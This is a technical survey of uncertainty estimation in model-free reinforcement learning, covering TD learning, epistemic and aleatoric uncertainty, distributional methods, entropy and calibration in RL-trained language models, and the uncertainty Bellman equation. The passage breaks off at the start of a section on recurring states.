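# Uncertainty estimation in model-free reinforcement learning and why it remains hard

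## What is there to be uncertain about when an agent learns without a model?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. It tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, so the right action may bring no reward now but a large one later. Agents trained this way have reached superhuman play in Go, chess and many video games.

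A model-free agent learns to predict the future reward of its actions without learning how its environment works. Some of these predictions are based on thousands of trials and others on none, but the predicted values alone don't show which are which. Uncertainty estimation is the attempt to measure how well experience supports each prediction.

### States, returns and values

Researchers usually describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of sets of states and actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, the probability p(s′|s,a) of each next state s′, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of future rewards: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.9, a reward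 ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now.

The Q-function gives the expected return after taking action a in state s and following π from then on:

Q^π(s,a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

The symbol E stands for the average over all the randomness in the environment and the policy. Everything after the first reward is itself a discounted return, which yields the Bellman equation:

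Q^π(s,a) = E[ r(s,a) + γ Q^π(s′,a′) ]

Here a′ is the action π picks in the next state s′. The Q-function of the best possible policy obeys the same equation, where a′ is instead the action with the highest value in s′.

### Learning from one step at a time

A model-based agent estimates the transition probabilities and rewards and then plans with them. *Bayesian Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Vaart, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car. A model-based program might represent the friction between tyres and road to predict where the car will go, while a model-free one learns only which actions take it to its destination. Learning without a model can save effort, since an agent rarely needs to predict everything about its surroundings to do a task well.

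The obvious model-free method is to follow the policy to the end of an episode, add up the rewards and average over many episodes. These Monte Carlo estimates are correct on average but very noisy, because each return adds up many random events. Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses the Bellman equation to learn from single steps:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The step size η sets how far the estimate moves. The quantity in brackets is the TD error. The term r + γQ(s′,a′) is a bootstrapped target, a training target that contains the learner's own prediction. In Q-learning, the best-known variant, a′ is the action with the highest current estimate.

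In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) gives the example of a corridor with three positions, s₁, s₂ and s₃, and an exit at each end. Leaving by the exit beyond s₃ gives a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0. All estimates start at 0, with γ = 0.9 and η = 1. In the first episode, the agent wanders until it steps forward out of s₃, so Q(s₃, forward) becomes 1. In the second, it steps from s₂ to s₃. The reward is 0 and the best estimate at s₃ is 1, so the target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, the TD error is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9, and Q(s₂, forward) rises from 0 to 0.9. (With η = 0.1, it would have risen to 0.09.) In the third episode, Q(s₁, forward) becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

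Those final numbers are correct. But during the first episode the agent stepped from s₁ to s₂ twice, and both times the TD error was zero even though the estimate was wrong by 0.81. The error was zero because the update compared one estimate with another, and the two matched.

A table of values works for three positions and fails for camera images, so deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network Q(s,a;θ), whose parameters θ training adjusts to reduce the TD loss:

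L(θ) = E[ ( r + γ Q(s′,a′;θ⁻) − Q(s,a;θ) )² ]

The average is over the agent's stored transitions (s, a, r, s′). The parameters θ⁻ belong to the target network, a copy of the value network that is either held fixed between periodic updates or updated slowly toward θ. Without this copy, every update to θ would also change the target. The deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari games from screen images, made target networks standard.

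The deep Q-network, a value-based method, learns Q and takes the action with the highest value. Finding that action takes a lot of computation when actions are continuous, like the torques in a robot's joints. Actor-critic methods therefore train two networks, an actor that outputs the action and a critic that estimates values, which are used to improve the actor. Lockwood and Si (2022) observed in *A Review of Uncertainty for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers generally estimate uncertainty on the critic. In both families, then, researchers usually estimate the uncertainty of a value network that learned from bootstrapped targets.

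### Chance and ignorance

*Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) uses a biased coin to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data, so it shrinks with more flips. Suppose someone wants to learn p, the coin's probability of landing heads, and at first considers every value of p equally likely. The distribution over values of p given the flips is called the posterior. After seven heads in ten flips, it has a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.13. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is about 0.014. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness of the next flip, which more data doesn't reduce. If p is 0.7 and heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the next flip has a standard deviation of 0.46 regardless of how many came before.

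In reinforcement learning, aleatoric uncertainty can come from random rewards, random or partly hidden states, and a policy that picks actions at random. Poker has plenty of it, unlike chess, whose rules include none. An agent that mistakes chance for ignorance may keep returning to a part of its environment where it has nothing left to learn. The boundary between chance and ignorance depends on what the agent can observe, as Lockwood and Si acknowledge. For example, braking distance will seem random to a car without a moisture sensor, but a car with the sensor can learn to predict much of that variation.

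### One step or the whole future

Epistemic uncertainty about Q is further complicated because a Q-value sums up all the rewards that follow. Suppose the agent in the same corridor has walked between s₁, s₂ and s₃ hundreds of times but has never stepped out beyond s₃. It does not know whether that exit gives a reward of 1 or 0, and considers both equally likely. It can therefore still be uncertain about the value of stepping forward from s₁, even though it has taken that step many times.

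The agent knows that going forward from s₁ gives a reward of 0 and leads to s₂, so its local uncertainty, the epistemic uncertainty about the immediate reward and next state, is zero. But under the policy "always go forward", the value of that step is 0.81 times the exit reward. The exit reward is unknown, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so Q(s₁, forward) has a standard deviation of 0.405. This is value uncertainty, and it depends on the policy because it includes everything unknown about later steps under that policy. Under a different policy, "turn back at s₃", the agent never uses the exit, so the value is certainly 0 and the value uncertainty is zero.

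The recorded data alone do not determine a single value function. If Q(s₃, forward) is 0, the forward values at s₂ and s₁ are also 0; if it is 10, they are 9 and 8.1. Both sets of values satisfy the Bellman equation on every forward step the agent has recorded, so both have zero TD error there. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion with a similar chain, in which the policy under evaluation takes an action absent from the data.

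There is a simple algebraic reason. Write Δ(s,a) for the error in the estimated value. Subtracting the true Bellman equation from the estimated one shows that the Bellman error, the average gap between an estimate and its target, equals

Δ(s,a) − γ E[ Δ(s′,a′) ]

Value errors that grow by the right factor from one step to the next cancel out in the Bellman error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a general result from Fujimoto and colleagues that, on an incomplete dataset, a value function can have zero Bellman error and an arbitrarily large value error. A small training loss is therefore weak evidence that a value network is right. Methods that estimate value uncertainty need some way to propagate uncertainty about the exit back to s₁.

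### Three uses for an error bar

The oldest use of uncertainty estimates is exploration. Many agents explore by occasionally taking a random action, which works badly when reward lies at the end of a long sequence of actions. If an agent must pick the correct one of two actions twenty times in a row, choosing at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) argues that value uncertainty should guide exploration instead, because it reflects the long-term objective that the policy is meant to maximise.

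One way for an agent to act on this uncertainty is to use an upper confidence bound. The agent adds a bonus to each estimated value in proportion to its uncertainty σ, then takes the action with the highest total, Q(s,a) + cσ(s,a). In the simplest case, a choice among slot machines, a standard bonus is c/√N after N tries of a machine, so machines the agent has rarely tried keep a large bonus until it tries them more.

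Thompson sampling draws one value function at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true, often for a whole episode. In the slot-machine case, the chance of choosing a machine then equals the probability, given the data so far, that it is the best.

Offline reinforcement learning calls for caution about uncertain actions, because the agent learns from a fixed dataset, perhaps the logs of an older controller, and cannot try anything out. Its value network still estimates values for actions missing from the dataset, and some of those estimates are too high by chance. Choosing the action with the highest estimate favors these errors, since the maximum of several noisy estimates is on average higher than the true maximum. An online agent would take the overrated action and receive less reward than predicted, which would correct the estimate. Without that feedback, one remedy is to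 subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from the value, so that the policy prefers actions that the data support.

An error bar might also help detect, after training, when the agent has met unfamiliar conditions. Lockwood and Si mention the possibility of flagging highly uncertain cases for human review. Zanger and colleagues tested a related ability in small grid worlds, where an agent could get the maximum score only by rejecting tasks it could not perform.

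Some of these uses need better estimates than others. A mistaken exploration bonus may only waste some trials, and the new data then correct it. In offline learning, the penalty has to be large where the value errors are large, because the agent cannot collect new data to correct a mistake. An alarm has to distinguish familiar conditions from unfamiliar ones that its designers may never have imagined, so an estimate that works for exploration may not work as a warning.

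### What supervised learning can take for granted

Supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples such as houses and their sale prices, has workable ways to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Bayesian methods start from a prior distribution over possible functions, add an assumption about the noise in the labels, and compute or approximate the posterior. Ensemble methods train several networks from different random starting points and treat their disagreement as a sign of missing data. With either approach, researchers can compare the stated uncertainty with the actual errors on labelled examples held back from training. For extremely wide networks, an exact formula gives the spread of an infinite ensemble, but Zanger and colleagues point out that it does not apply to value networks trained with bootstrapped targets. These methods rely on true labels, data that arrive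 independently of the learner's choices, and a fixed function to learn, none of which a model-free agent has.

Model-free value learning has no true labels. Unlike a sale price, which is a fact, the target r + γQ(s′,a′) contains a prediction that is itself uncertain. Van der Vaart notes that it is not immediately clear how a posterior should take that uncertainty into account. A target network makes the targets change more slowly, but they still depend just as much on the learner's own estimates. Monte Carlo returns contain no predictions, so they provide an independent check, but a noisy one, and only for states and actions from which someone can run the policy.

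The agent also chooses its own data. If it wrongly concludes that the corridor's exit is worthless, it stops going there and never gets the experience that would correct the mistake. Learning can also become unstable when the data come from a policy other than the one being evaluated. Murphy describes a classic seven-state example in which every true value is zero and the function approximator can represent those values exactly, yet TD learning on another policy's data drives the parameters to infinity.

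Finally, the policy under evaluation changes as the agent improves it, so the values being estimated change too, unlike house prices, which stay the same as the network's predictions improve. In the corridor, switching from "turn back at s₃" to "always go forward" raises the standard deviation of Q(s₁, forward) from 0 to 0.405 without any new observations.

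## Does randomness in actions or returns show what the agent does not know?

Measuring value uncertainty requires adding to a standard agent, so it makes sense to check first whether standard agents already produce a usable signal. A deep Q-network doesn't, because it outputs a single number per action with no error bar, as Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) note in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*. But many actor-critic agents output a probability distribution over actions, and some value-based agents output one over returns. Readers can easily mistake the spread of either distribution for a measure of what the agent does not know.

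### Policy entropy

The standard measure of a policy's randomness in state s is its entropy:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Entropy is zero if the policy always picks the same action, and highest if it picks all actions equally often. With two actions and natural logarithms, the maximum is 0.69.

Suppose two corridors of equal length lead to the same reward, and an agent has walked each a thousand times. It has nothing left to learn about the choice. A policy that picks each corridor with equal probability is as good as any other, and its entropy is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two options.

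Low entropy in a state the agent knows nothing about is a more dangerous error. A policy that takes one of two actions 99% of the time has an entropy of only 0.056 nats. If the network generalizes that preference to a state the agent has never seen, the entropy there is just as low. Ordinary training adjusts the network only on states in the data, so nothing pushes entropy up elsewhere.

Charpentier and colleagues cite a proof that policies built from standard ReLU networks become overconfident on extreme inputs. These networks are piecewise linear, so as an input moves far enough in one direction, the gaps between the scores for different actions typically grow in proportion to the distance. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and large gaps make one action nearly certain. With two actions, a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 88%, and a gap of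 20 gives it more than 99.9999%.

A policy's entropy has some connection to experience. A new policy often starts out almost random and becomes less so in the states it visits, which is one reason researchers have tried using entropy to detect unfamiliar situations. But other things also affect how much the randomness decreases.

### What sets the amount of randomness

The entropy bonus rewards the agent for acting randomly so that it keeps exploring. Soft actor-critic, a widely used method for robot control, maximises the sum of r + αH(π(·|s)) over time, where the temperature α sets how strongly randomness is rewarded. The best policy under this objective picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q includes future bonuses. If an agent knows for certain that two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0, its policy has an entropy of 0.58 at α = 1 and 0.0005 at α = 0.1, even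 though the agent knows the same amount in both cases.

In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) adjusted the temperature automatically until the policy's average entropy met a target. The target was minus the number of action dimensions, which is −6 for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with six joint torques. The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative. For example, a torque spread evenly over an interval of width 0.37, out of a possible range of 2, has an entropy of −1. Haarnoja and colleagues expected the average entropy to equal the target because the policy with the highest return is deterministic when the agent can observe the full state. More data would not change this average. Entropy can still vary between states, and they wanted it to be higher where the best action is unclear. But that variation depends on the estimated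 gaps between action values, which are unreliable where data are missing.

Without an entropy bonus, maximising reward tends to remove randomness from the policy even where doubt is justified. Suppose the evidence gives one answer to a question a 60% chance of being right and another answer 40%. Always giving the first answer earns 0.6 on average, while giving each answer as often as it is likely to be right earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The best policy therefore has zero entropy and is wrong 40% of the time. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes this tendency in language models, where training for expected reward can put most of the probability on a single output.

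### Distributions of returns

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of the return instead of only its mean. If Z(s,a) is the random return after taking action a in state s, then Q(s,a) is the average of Z(s,a), and the Bellman equation becomes

Z(s,a) =ᴰ r + γZ(s′,a′)

where =ᴰ means that both sides have the same probability distribution.

C51, the method that made the approach popular, represents this distribution as probabilities over fixed, evenly spaced return values. *Plasticine* (2025) sets out the steps. The network gives each value a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For each stored transition, the algorithm takes the target network's distribution for the next state, multiplies its return values by γ and adds the reward. The results usually fall between the fixed values, so the algorithm divides their probability among neighboring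 fixed values. It then trains the network to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the target and predicted distributions.

In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) reversed C51's arrangement by giving N return values equal probability and learning the values themselves. Each value estimates a quantile, the level below which a fraction τ of returns fall. If u is the sampled return minus the estimate, the loss is τu when u is positive and (1 − τ)|u| when it is negative. For τ = 0.9, an estimate that is too low produces nine times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount, so the estimate settles where 90% of returns lie below it. On Atari games, a smoothed version of this loss gave a median score 33% higher than C51's.

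Suppose a slot machine pays 0 or 10 with equal chance. After a million pulls, a good distributional agent puts half the probability on 0 and half on 10, so its predicted payout has a standard deviation of 5. The error in its estimate of the mean is about 5/√1,000,000 = 0.005. As with the biased coin, more trials reduce this error but not the spread, because the spread is aleatoric.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) shows how an agent loses reward when it treats randomness in returns as uncertainty about their means. In its example, one action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, another always gives 1 − ε for some ε below 0.5, and the agent knows both reward distributions. Proper Thompson sampling draws from the agent's beliefs about the mean rewards. Since the agent is certain of both means, it always picks the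 second action. An agent that samples from the distribution of returns instead picks the first action whenever it draws a 1, which happens half the time. With ε = 0.1, each such choice loses 0.4 reward on average, so the agent loses an average of 0.2 per step indefinitely.

The terminology has made this mistake easier to make. Dabney and colleagues called Z the "value distribution", though they warned that it was not designed to capture uncertainty in the value estimate. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023) uses "return distribution" instead for that reason. To get a true distribution over values, as *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it, one draws a possible environment from the posterior, averages all the returns in that environment to get one value, and repeats.

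Return distributions are mainly but not entirely aleatoric, because a network has to learn them. In the corridor whose exit reward is either 0 or 1, nothing is random, so the correct return distribution is a single point. But before the agent has tried the exit, the network's quantiles there depend on its starting parameters and other training, so they may be far apart or close together. Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019) showed in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this makes the variance of one network's quantiles a biased estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

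Their remedy uses two networks, A and B, that approximate independent draws from a posterior. If yᵢ is a network's i-th quantile, then

epistemic variance ≈ ½ · averageᵢ (yᵢᴬ − yᵢᴮ)²

aleatoric variance ≈ covarianceᵢ (yᵢᴬ, yᵢᴮ)

For the slot machine that the agent has tried many times, both networks give quantiles of 0 and 10, so the epistemic variance is 0 and the aleatoric variance is 25. Where data are missing, errors that the networks don't share appear in the epistemic estimate and tend to cancel in the aleatoric estimate.

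Clements and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with a cliff. A windy path along the edge had an expected return of 4.8, and a safe path had a guaranteed return of 4. Two risk-averse agents learned to take the safe path, but the one using a single network's quantile variance took longer to find it and fell more often than the one using the covariance. On MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, a risk-neutral version that used the epistemic estimate to explore scored higher than ordinary quantile learning.

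The useful signal here came from disagreement between networks, which the return distribution alone does not contain. Clements and colleagues acknowledge that, with bootstrapped targets, this disagreement measures one-step uncertainty about the target rather than uncertainty about the total return.

### Language models without a value network

Reinforcement learning is now a large part of training language models to reason. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the final answer and typically gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

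Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method, trains a value network alongside the language model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) saves that expense by sampling a group of responses to the same prompt and comparing their rewards. The advantage of response i, which sets how strongly training reinforces it, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

If six of eight responses are correct, the group mean of 0.75 is a Monte Carlo estimate of the model's current success rate on that prompt, with a standard error of about 0.15. Computing this mean requires a checker with the right answer, and GRPO does not train a network to predict it for new prompts. A user's new question therefore comes with no estimate of value or of its uncertainty. Ensembles of reward models don't provide one, since they measure uncertainty about the reward. The remaining signals are token entropy,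 agreement among repeated answers, and the confidence expressed in the model's output.

Researchers usually average token entropy over a response, but much of that entropy comes from uncertainty about wording. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that high-entropy tokens often include connecting words such as "first", "because" and "however". Many continuations are possible at those points whether or not the model has learned the answer.

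Entropy also tends to collapse during training. In one search agent's training run, logged in *What Broke & Why* (2026), it fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traced such declines to the covariance between an action's probability and its advantage. Reinforcing a token that is already likely lowers entropy, while reinforcing a rare one raises it. Likely tokens usually earn above-average rewards, so entropy keeps falling.

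A model can evidently gain ability without losing much entropy. Cui and colleagues fitted the relation R = −a·exp(H) + b between performance R and entropy H, which suggests that performance improves only as entropy falls and reaches its limit at H = 0, but this relation describes runs without intervention. When the same team restricted the updates with the highest covariance, entropy stayed more than ten times higher than the ordinary run's plateau. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for the method, a 32-billion-parameter model also improved, averaging 52.2 on seven mathematics benchmarks against 45.8 with plain GRPO.

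The best evidence on what sets a policy's entropy comes from *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Jin, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B repeatedly with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. GRPO clips its updates, ignoring any further incentive to raise a token's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value. Raising this limit to 1.28, with the same starting model and problems, made entropy rise during training instead of collapsing.

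Models trained on fewer problems ended up with lower entropy, whereas a measure of ignorance should be higher with less data. A model trained on about 600 problems performed comparably to one trained on all 17,000. Entropy fell further on prompts from the training domain than on others, as it should if it reflects familiarity. But it fell on both, and it correlated only weakly with accuracy across prompts.

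Developers can train a model directly for low entropy. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses negative entropy as the entire reward, with no labelled answers. This training lowers entropy without giving the model any new evidence about which answers are right.

### Calibration after training

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are right. Jin and colleagues found that, before training, their model generally assigned higher probabilities to its correct responses than to its incorrect ones. After GRPO, both sets of probabilities had risen and the gap had narrowed. A negative entropy bonus, which speeds up collapse, worsened this effect, while a positive one reduced it.

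The way the advantage is calculated can also cause overconfidence. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of partly random events, with the log-likelihood of the observed outcome as the reward. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and a group contains two predictions, 80% and 95%. The 95% prediction scores 0.17 higher when the event happens and 1.39 lower when it doesn't, so its average reward is lower, as it should be. But dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the two advantages +1 and −1 whether or not the event happens. The overconfident prediction then gets +1 80% of the time and −1 20% of the time, so its average advantage is +0.6 and training reinforces it.

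Bereket and Leskovec found that the effect was large when they trained Qwen3-4B on results from real CRISPR experiments to predict whether altering one gene would strongly affect a chosen pattern of gene activity. They measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency across bins of similar predictions. It was 0.29 with standard GRPO and at most 0.04 with PPO, a leave-one-out method, or GRPO without the division. All four methods were 67% or 68% accurate.

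Ordinary correctness rewards create a different problem, because they never penalise a wrong guess more than an admission of ignorance. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer, and added a penalty based on the Brier score:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The term (q − p)² is smallest when the model's stated confidence q equals p, so the reward favors accurate confidence. The expected reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. For an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model states 60% and 0.20 if it claims certainty.

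If the penalty is logarithmic instead, a deliberately wrong answer can score higher than an honest attempt. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, given with 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. Damani and colleagues therefore require a bounded scoring rule. Scoring confidence without also rewarding correctness has a similar flaw. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives conditions under which a reward encourages both accuracy and calibration.

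Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from a modified HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets. AUROC here is the probability that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one.

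| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, confidence from a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

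With the correctness reward alone, the model's calibration error equalled its error rate, which was 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 elsewhere. A model that always claimed complete certainty would produce these figures and the AUROC of 0.50. Adding the Brier term made stated confidence informative with almost no loss of accuracy. Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

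Later work has examined obstacles to this kind of training. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, derived a conflict between the gradients for accuracy and calibration, and reported that separating the two objectives improved calibration while matching GRPO's accuracy. This is compatible with the Brier result, which concerns the best possible output, not how training reaches it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies an exploration problem. A model that starts with nearly uniform high confidence rarely states lower values, so training has few of them to reinforce. First training the model to state a wider range of confidence levels improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

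*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) uses agreement in meaning among sampled answers instead of stated confidence. Its reward encourages correct answers to agree with the rest of their group and wrong ones to disagree. Comparing meanings removes differences in wording from the signal, but a model can still give the same wrong answer every time.

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence would not show whether uncertainty comes from ignorance or chance. A stated confidence of 50% is right for a coin flip and may also be right for an obscure fact that the model has only partly learned, but more data would reduce the uncertainty only about the fact. Damani and colleagues do not distinguish between the two. Their model learned its confidence from checked answers, much as a supervised network learns from labels, and its confidence was least reliable on questions unlike those it was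 trained on. Its calibration error rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on the other datasets, where it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

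## How does ignorance about later states affect the value of earlier ones?

In principle, an agent could determine the correct uncertainty about a value by considering every environment that could have produced its data.

### A posterior over environments

For a fixed policy, each environment has exactly one Q-function, so a posterior over environments implies a posterior over Q-functions. The standard deviation of Q(s,a) under that posterior is the value uncertainty.

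In the corridor with the untried exit, only two environments remain possible. Going forward from s₁, s₂ and s₃ is worth 0.81, 0.9 and 1 respectively in one environment, and 0 from all three states in the other. The three values are therefore correlated, and going forward cannot be worth 0.81 from s₁ but 0 from s₃.

In a small environment, an agent can maintain such a posterior by keeping counts. The transition counts determine a Dirichlet distribution, the standard posterior over a set of probabilities, and the observed rewards determine a normal distribution for each mean reward. Drawing once from every distribution gives a complete environment, and solving that environment's Bellman equation gives one sample of the Q-function.

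Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning applies Thompson sampling to whole environments. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one environment from its posterior, computes the best policy for it and follows that policy until the episode ends. In the corridor, the agent has an even chance of drawing the environment where the exit gives a reward. If it does, it walks straight to the exit and finds out in one episode whether the reward is there. As Janz, Hron and colleagues (2018) explain in *Successor Uncertainties*, the method works very well in small tabular problems, but it takes a lot of computation and makes no use of similarities between states, such as two images that look alike.

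A model-free agent has no posterior over environments to sample from, so researchers have looked for ways to directly estimate the variance of Q or sample Q.

### The uncertainty Bellman equation

TD learning passes value back from later states to earlier ones. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2017) showed that an agent can pass back variance in much the same way.

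Let M be an environment drawn from the posterior, with mean rewards r_M and transition probabilities p_M, and let a′ be the action that the policy takes in s′. The Bellman equation for M is

Q_M(s,a) = r_M(s,a) + γ Σ p_M(s′|s,a) Q_M(s′,a′)

where the sum runs over next states s′. The next step is to take the variance of both sides over M. The proof requires that no state recurs within an episode, and that what the agent believes about one state and action is independent of what it believes about others. The later values then have nothing to do with the reward or the transition probabilities at (s,a), and the variances add:

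Var[Q_M(s,a)] = Var[r_M(s,a)] + γ² Var[ Σ p_M(s′|s,a) Q_M(s′,a′) ]

The discount is squared because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ².

If the agent knows the transition probabilities, the sum is a weighted average of later values. Its variance is at most the weighted average of their variances, since errors in an average can partly cancel. Unknown transition probabilities add more variance, which O'Donoghue and colleagues bound with Q_max, the largest absolute value that Q could have. Collecting the one-step terms into ν(s,a), the local uncertainty, gives the uncertainty Bellman equation:

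u(s,a) = ν(s,a) + γ² E[ u(s′,a′) ]

ν(s,a) = Var[r_M(s,a)] + γ² Q_max² Σ Var[p_M(s′|s,a)] / E[p_M(s′|s,a)]

Nothing is uncertain after the end of an episode, so u equals the true variance there. Working backward one step at a time shows that u is never smaller than the true variance at any earlier step. (The published proof covers the undiscounted case, γ = 1.)

In the corridor, under the policy "always go forward", ν is 0.25 at s₃ and zero elsewhere. The equation gives u = 0.81 × 0.25 = 0.2025 at s₂ and 0.81 × 0.2025 = 0.164 at s₁. The square root of 0.164 is 0.405, the correct answer.

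Many exploration methods instead give the agent a bonus at each step proportional to the standard deviation at that step. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that this exaggerates the uncertainty of long paths. Suppose one action ends the episode with a single reward whose noise has variance 1, while another leads through ten states, each with a reward whose noise has variance 0.1. After n tries of each action, both value estimates have variance 1/n. Adding up standard deviations gives the first action a bonus of 1/√n and the second a bonus of 10 × √(0.1/n), or about 3.2/√n. The agent would have to try the long path ten times as often as the short one for the two bonuses to match.

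To use their equation without a model, O'Donoghue and colleagues gave a deep Q-network a second output for u and trained it by TD learning, replacing the reward with ν and γ with γ². When values are stored in a table, ν shrinks in proportion to 1/N after N visits. For screen images, they replaced 1/N with φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ, where φ is the vector of features in the network's last hidden layer and Φ stacks the vectors from earlier states where the agent took the same action. This number is large when the current features are unlike the earlier ones.

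On 57 Atari games, the median score was 79% of human level with occasional random actions and 95% with Thompson sampling based on u. It reached 126% when the agent added up local uncertainty over 150 steps before each update. These scores don't show that u was the right size. Atari agents revisit states and keep changing their policy, which violates the method's assumptions, and O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the deep version a heuristic. They also multiplied √u by 0.01, a factor they picked by comparing scores, so the experiment tested only the relative sizes of u.

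### Averaging over several futures

The bound is exact in the corridor, where nothing is random, but it can be too high when the next state is random. Suppose a step leads to one of two states with probability ½ each, and the errors in their values are independent, each with variance 1. Leaving the discount aside, the value of the step is the average of the two later values, which has a variance of ½. The uncertainty Bellman equation averages the two variances instead, which gives 1.

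Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, worked out exactly how much the bound overshoots. They started from a tighter version that Zhou and colleagues had published in 2020. Its local term, w(s), is the variance in the expected next value that comes from not knowing the transition probabilities, with the value of each next state held at its posterior mean. Luis and colleagues proved that replacing w(s) with w(s) − g(s) gives the true variance, where

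g(s) = E_M[ Var( V_M(s′) − V̄(s′) ) ]

Here V_M(s′) is the value of the next state in environment M, and V̄(s′) is its posterior mean. The inner variance is over the next states that could follow s in M, so g(s) measures how much the error in the value varies across those states.

In the two-state example, g is ½. The agent knows the transition probabilities, so w is 0 and the corrected local term is −½. This negative term removes the variance that cancels in the average. The correction is zero when nothing is uncertain or when both the environment and the policy are deterministic. In an example with two unknown transition probabilities, Luis and colleagues calculated a true variance of 15.7, while the earlier bound gave 21.3, which is 36% too high.

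They tested the correction on Deep Sea, a square grid in which the agent moves down one row per step and chooses left or right each time. Each move right carries a small penalty, but only an agent that goes right at every step reaches the reward in the far corner. On grids of up to 40 by 40, an agent that explored with the corrected equation lost less reward over 1,000 episodes than agents that used Zhou's bound, the raw variance of sampled Q-functions, or posterior sampling. All of these agents learned a model of the environment, which the correction requires because it averages over sampled environments.

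In *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023), Luis, Bottero and colleagues report that the exact version was hard to use with neural networks. In many environments w averaged only about 0.001, and it can be small even where the value networks disagree strongly. This happens because w depends on how the average value differs between predicted next states, so it is close to zero where those states have similar average values. The team replaced w with the variance across the value networks, which is larger but makes the result an upper bound again.

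### When the same unknown comes back

Both the original equation and the corrected one require that no state recurs within an episode. An environment with one state and one action, which always leads back to that state, shows how much this requirement matters. The mean reward m is unknown, with a posterior variance of 1, and γ = 0.9.

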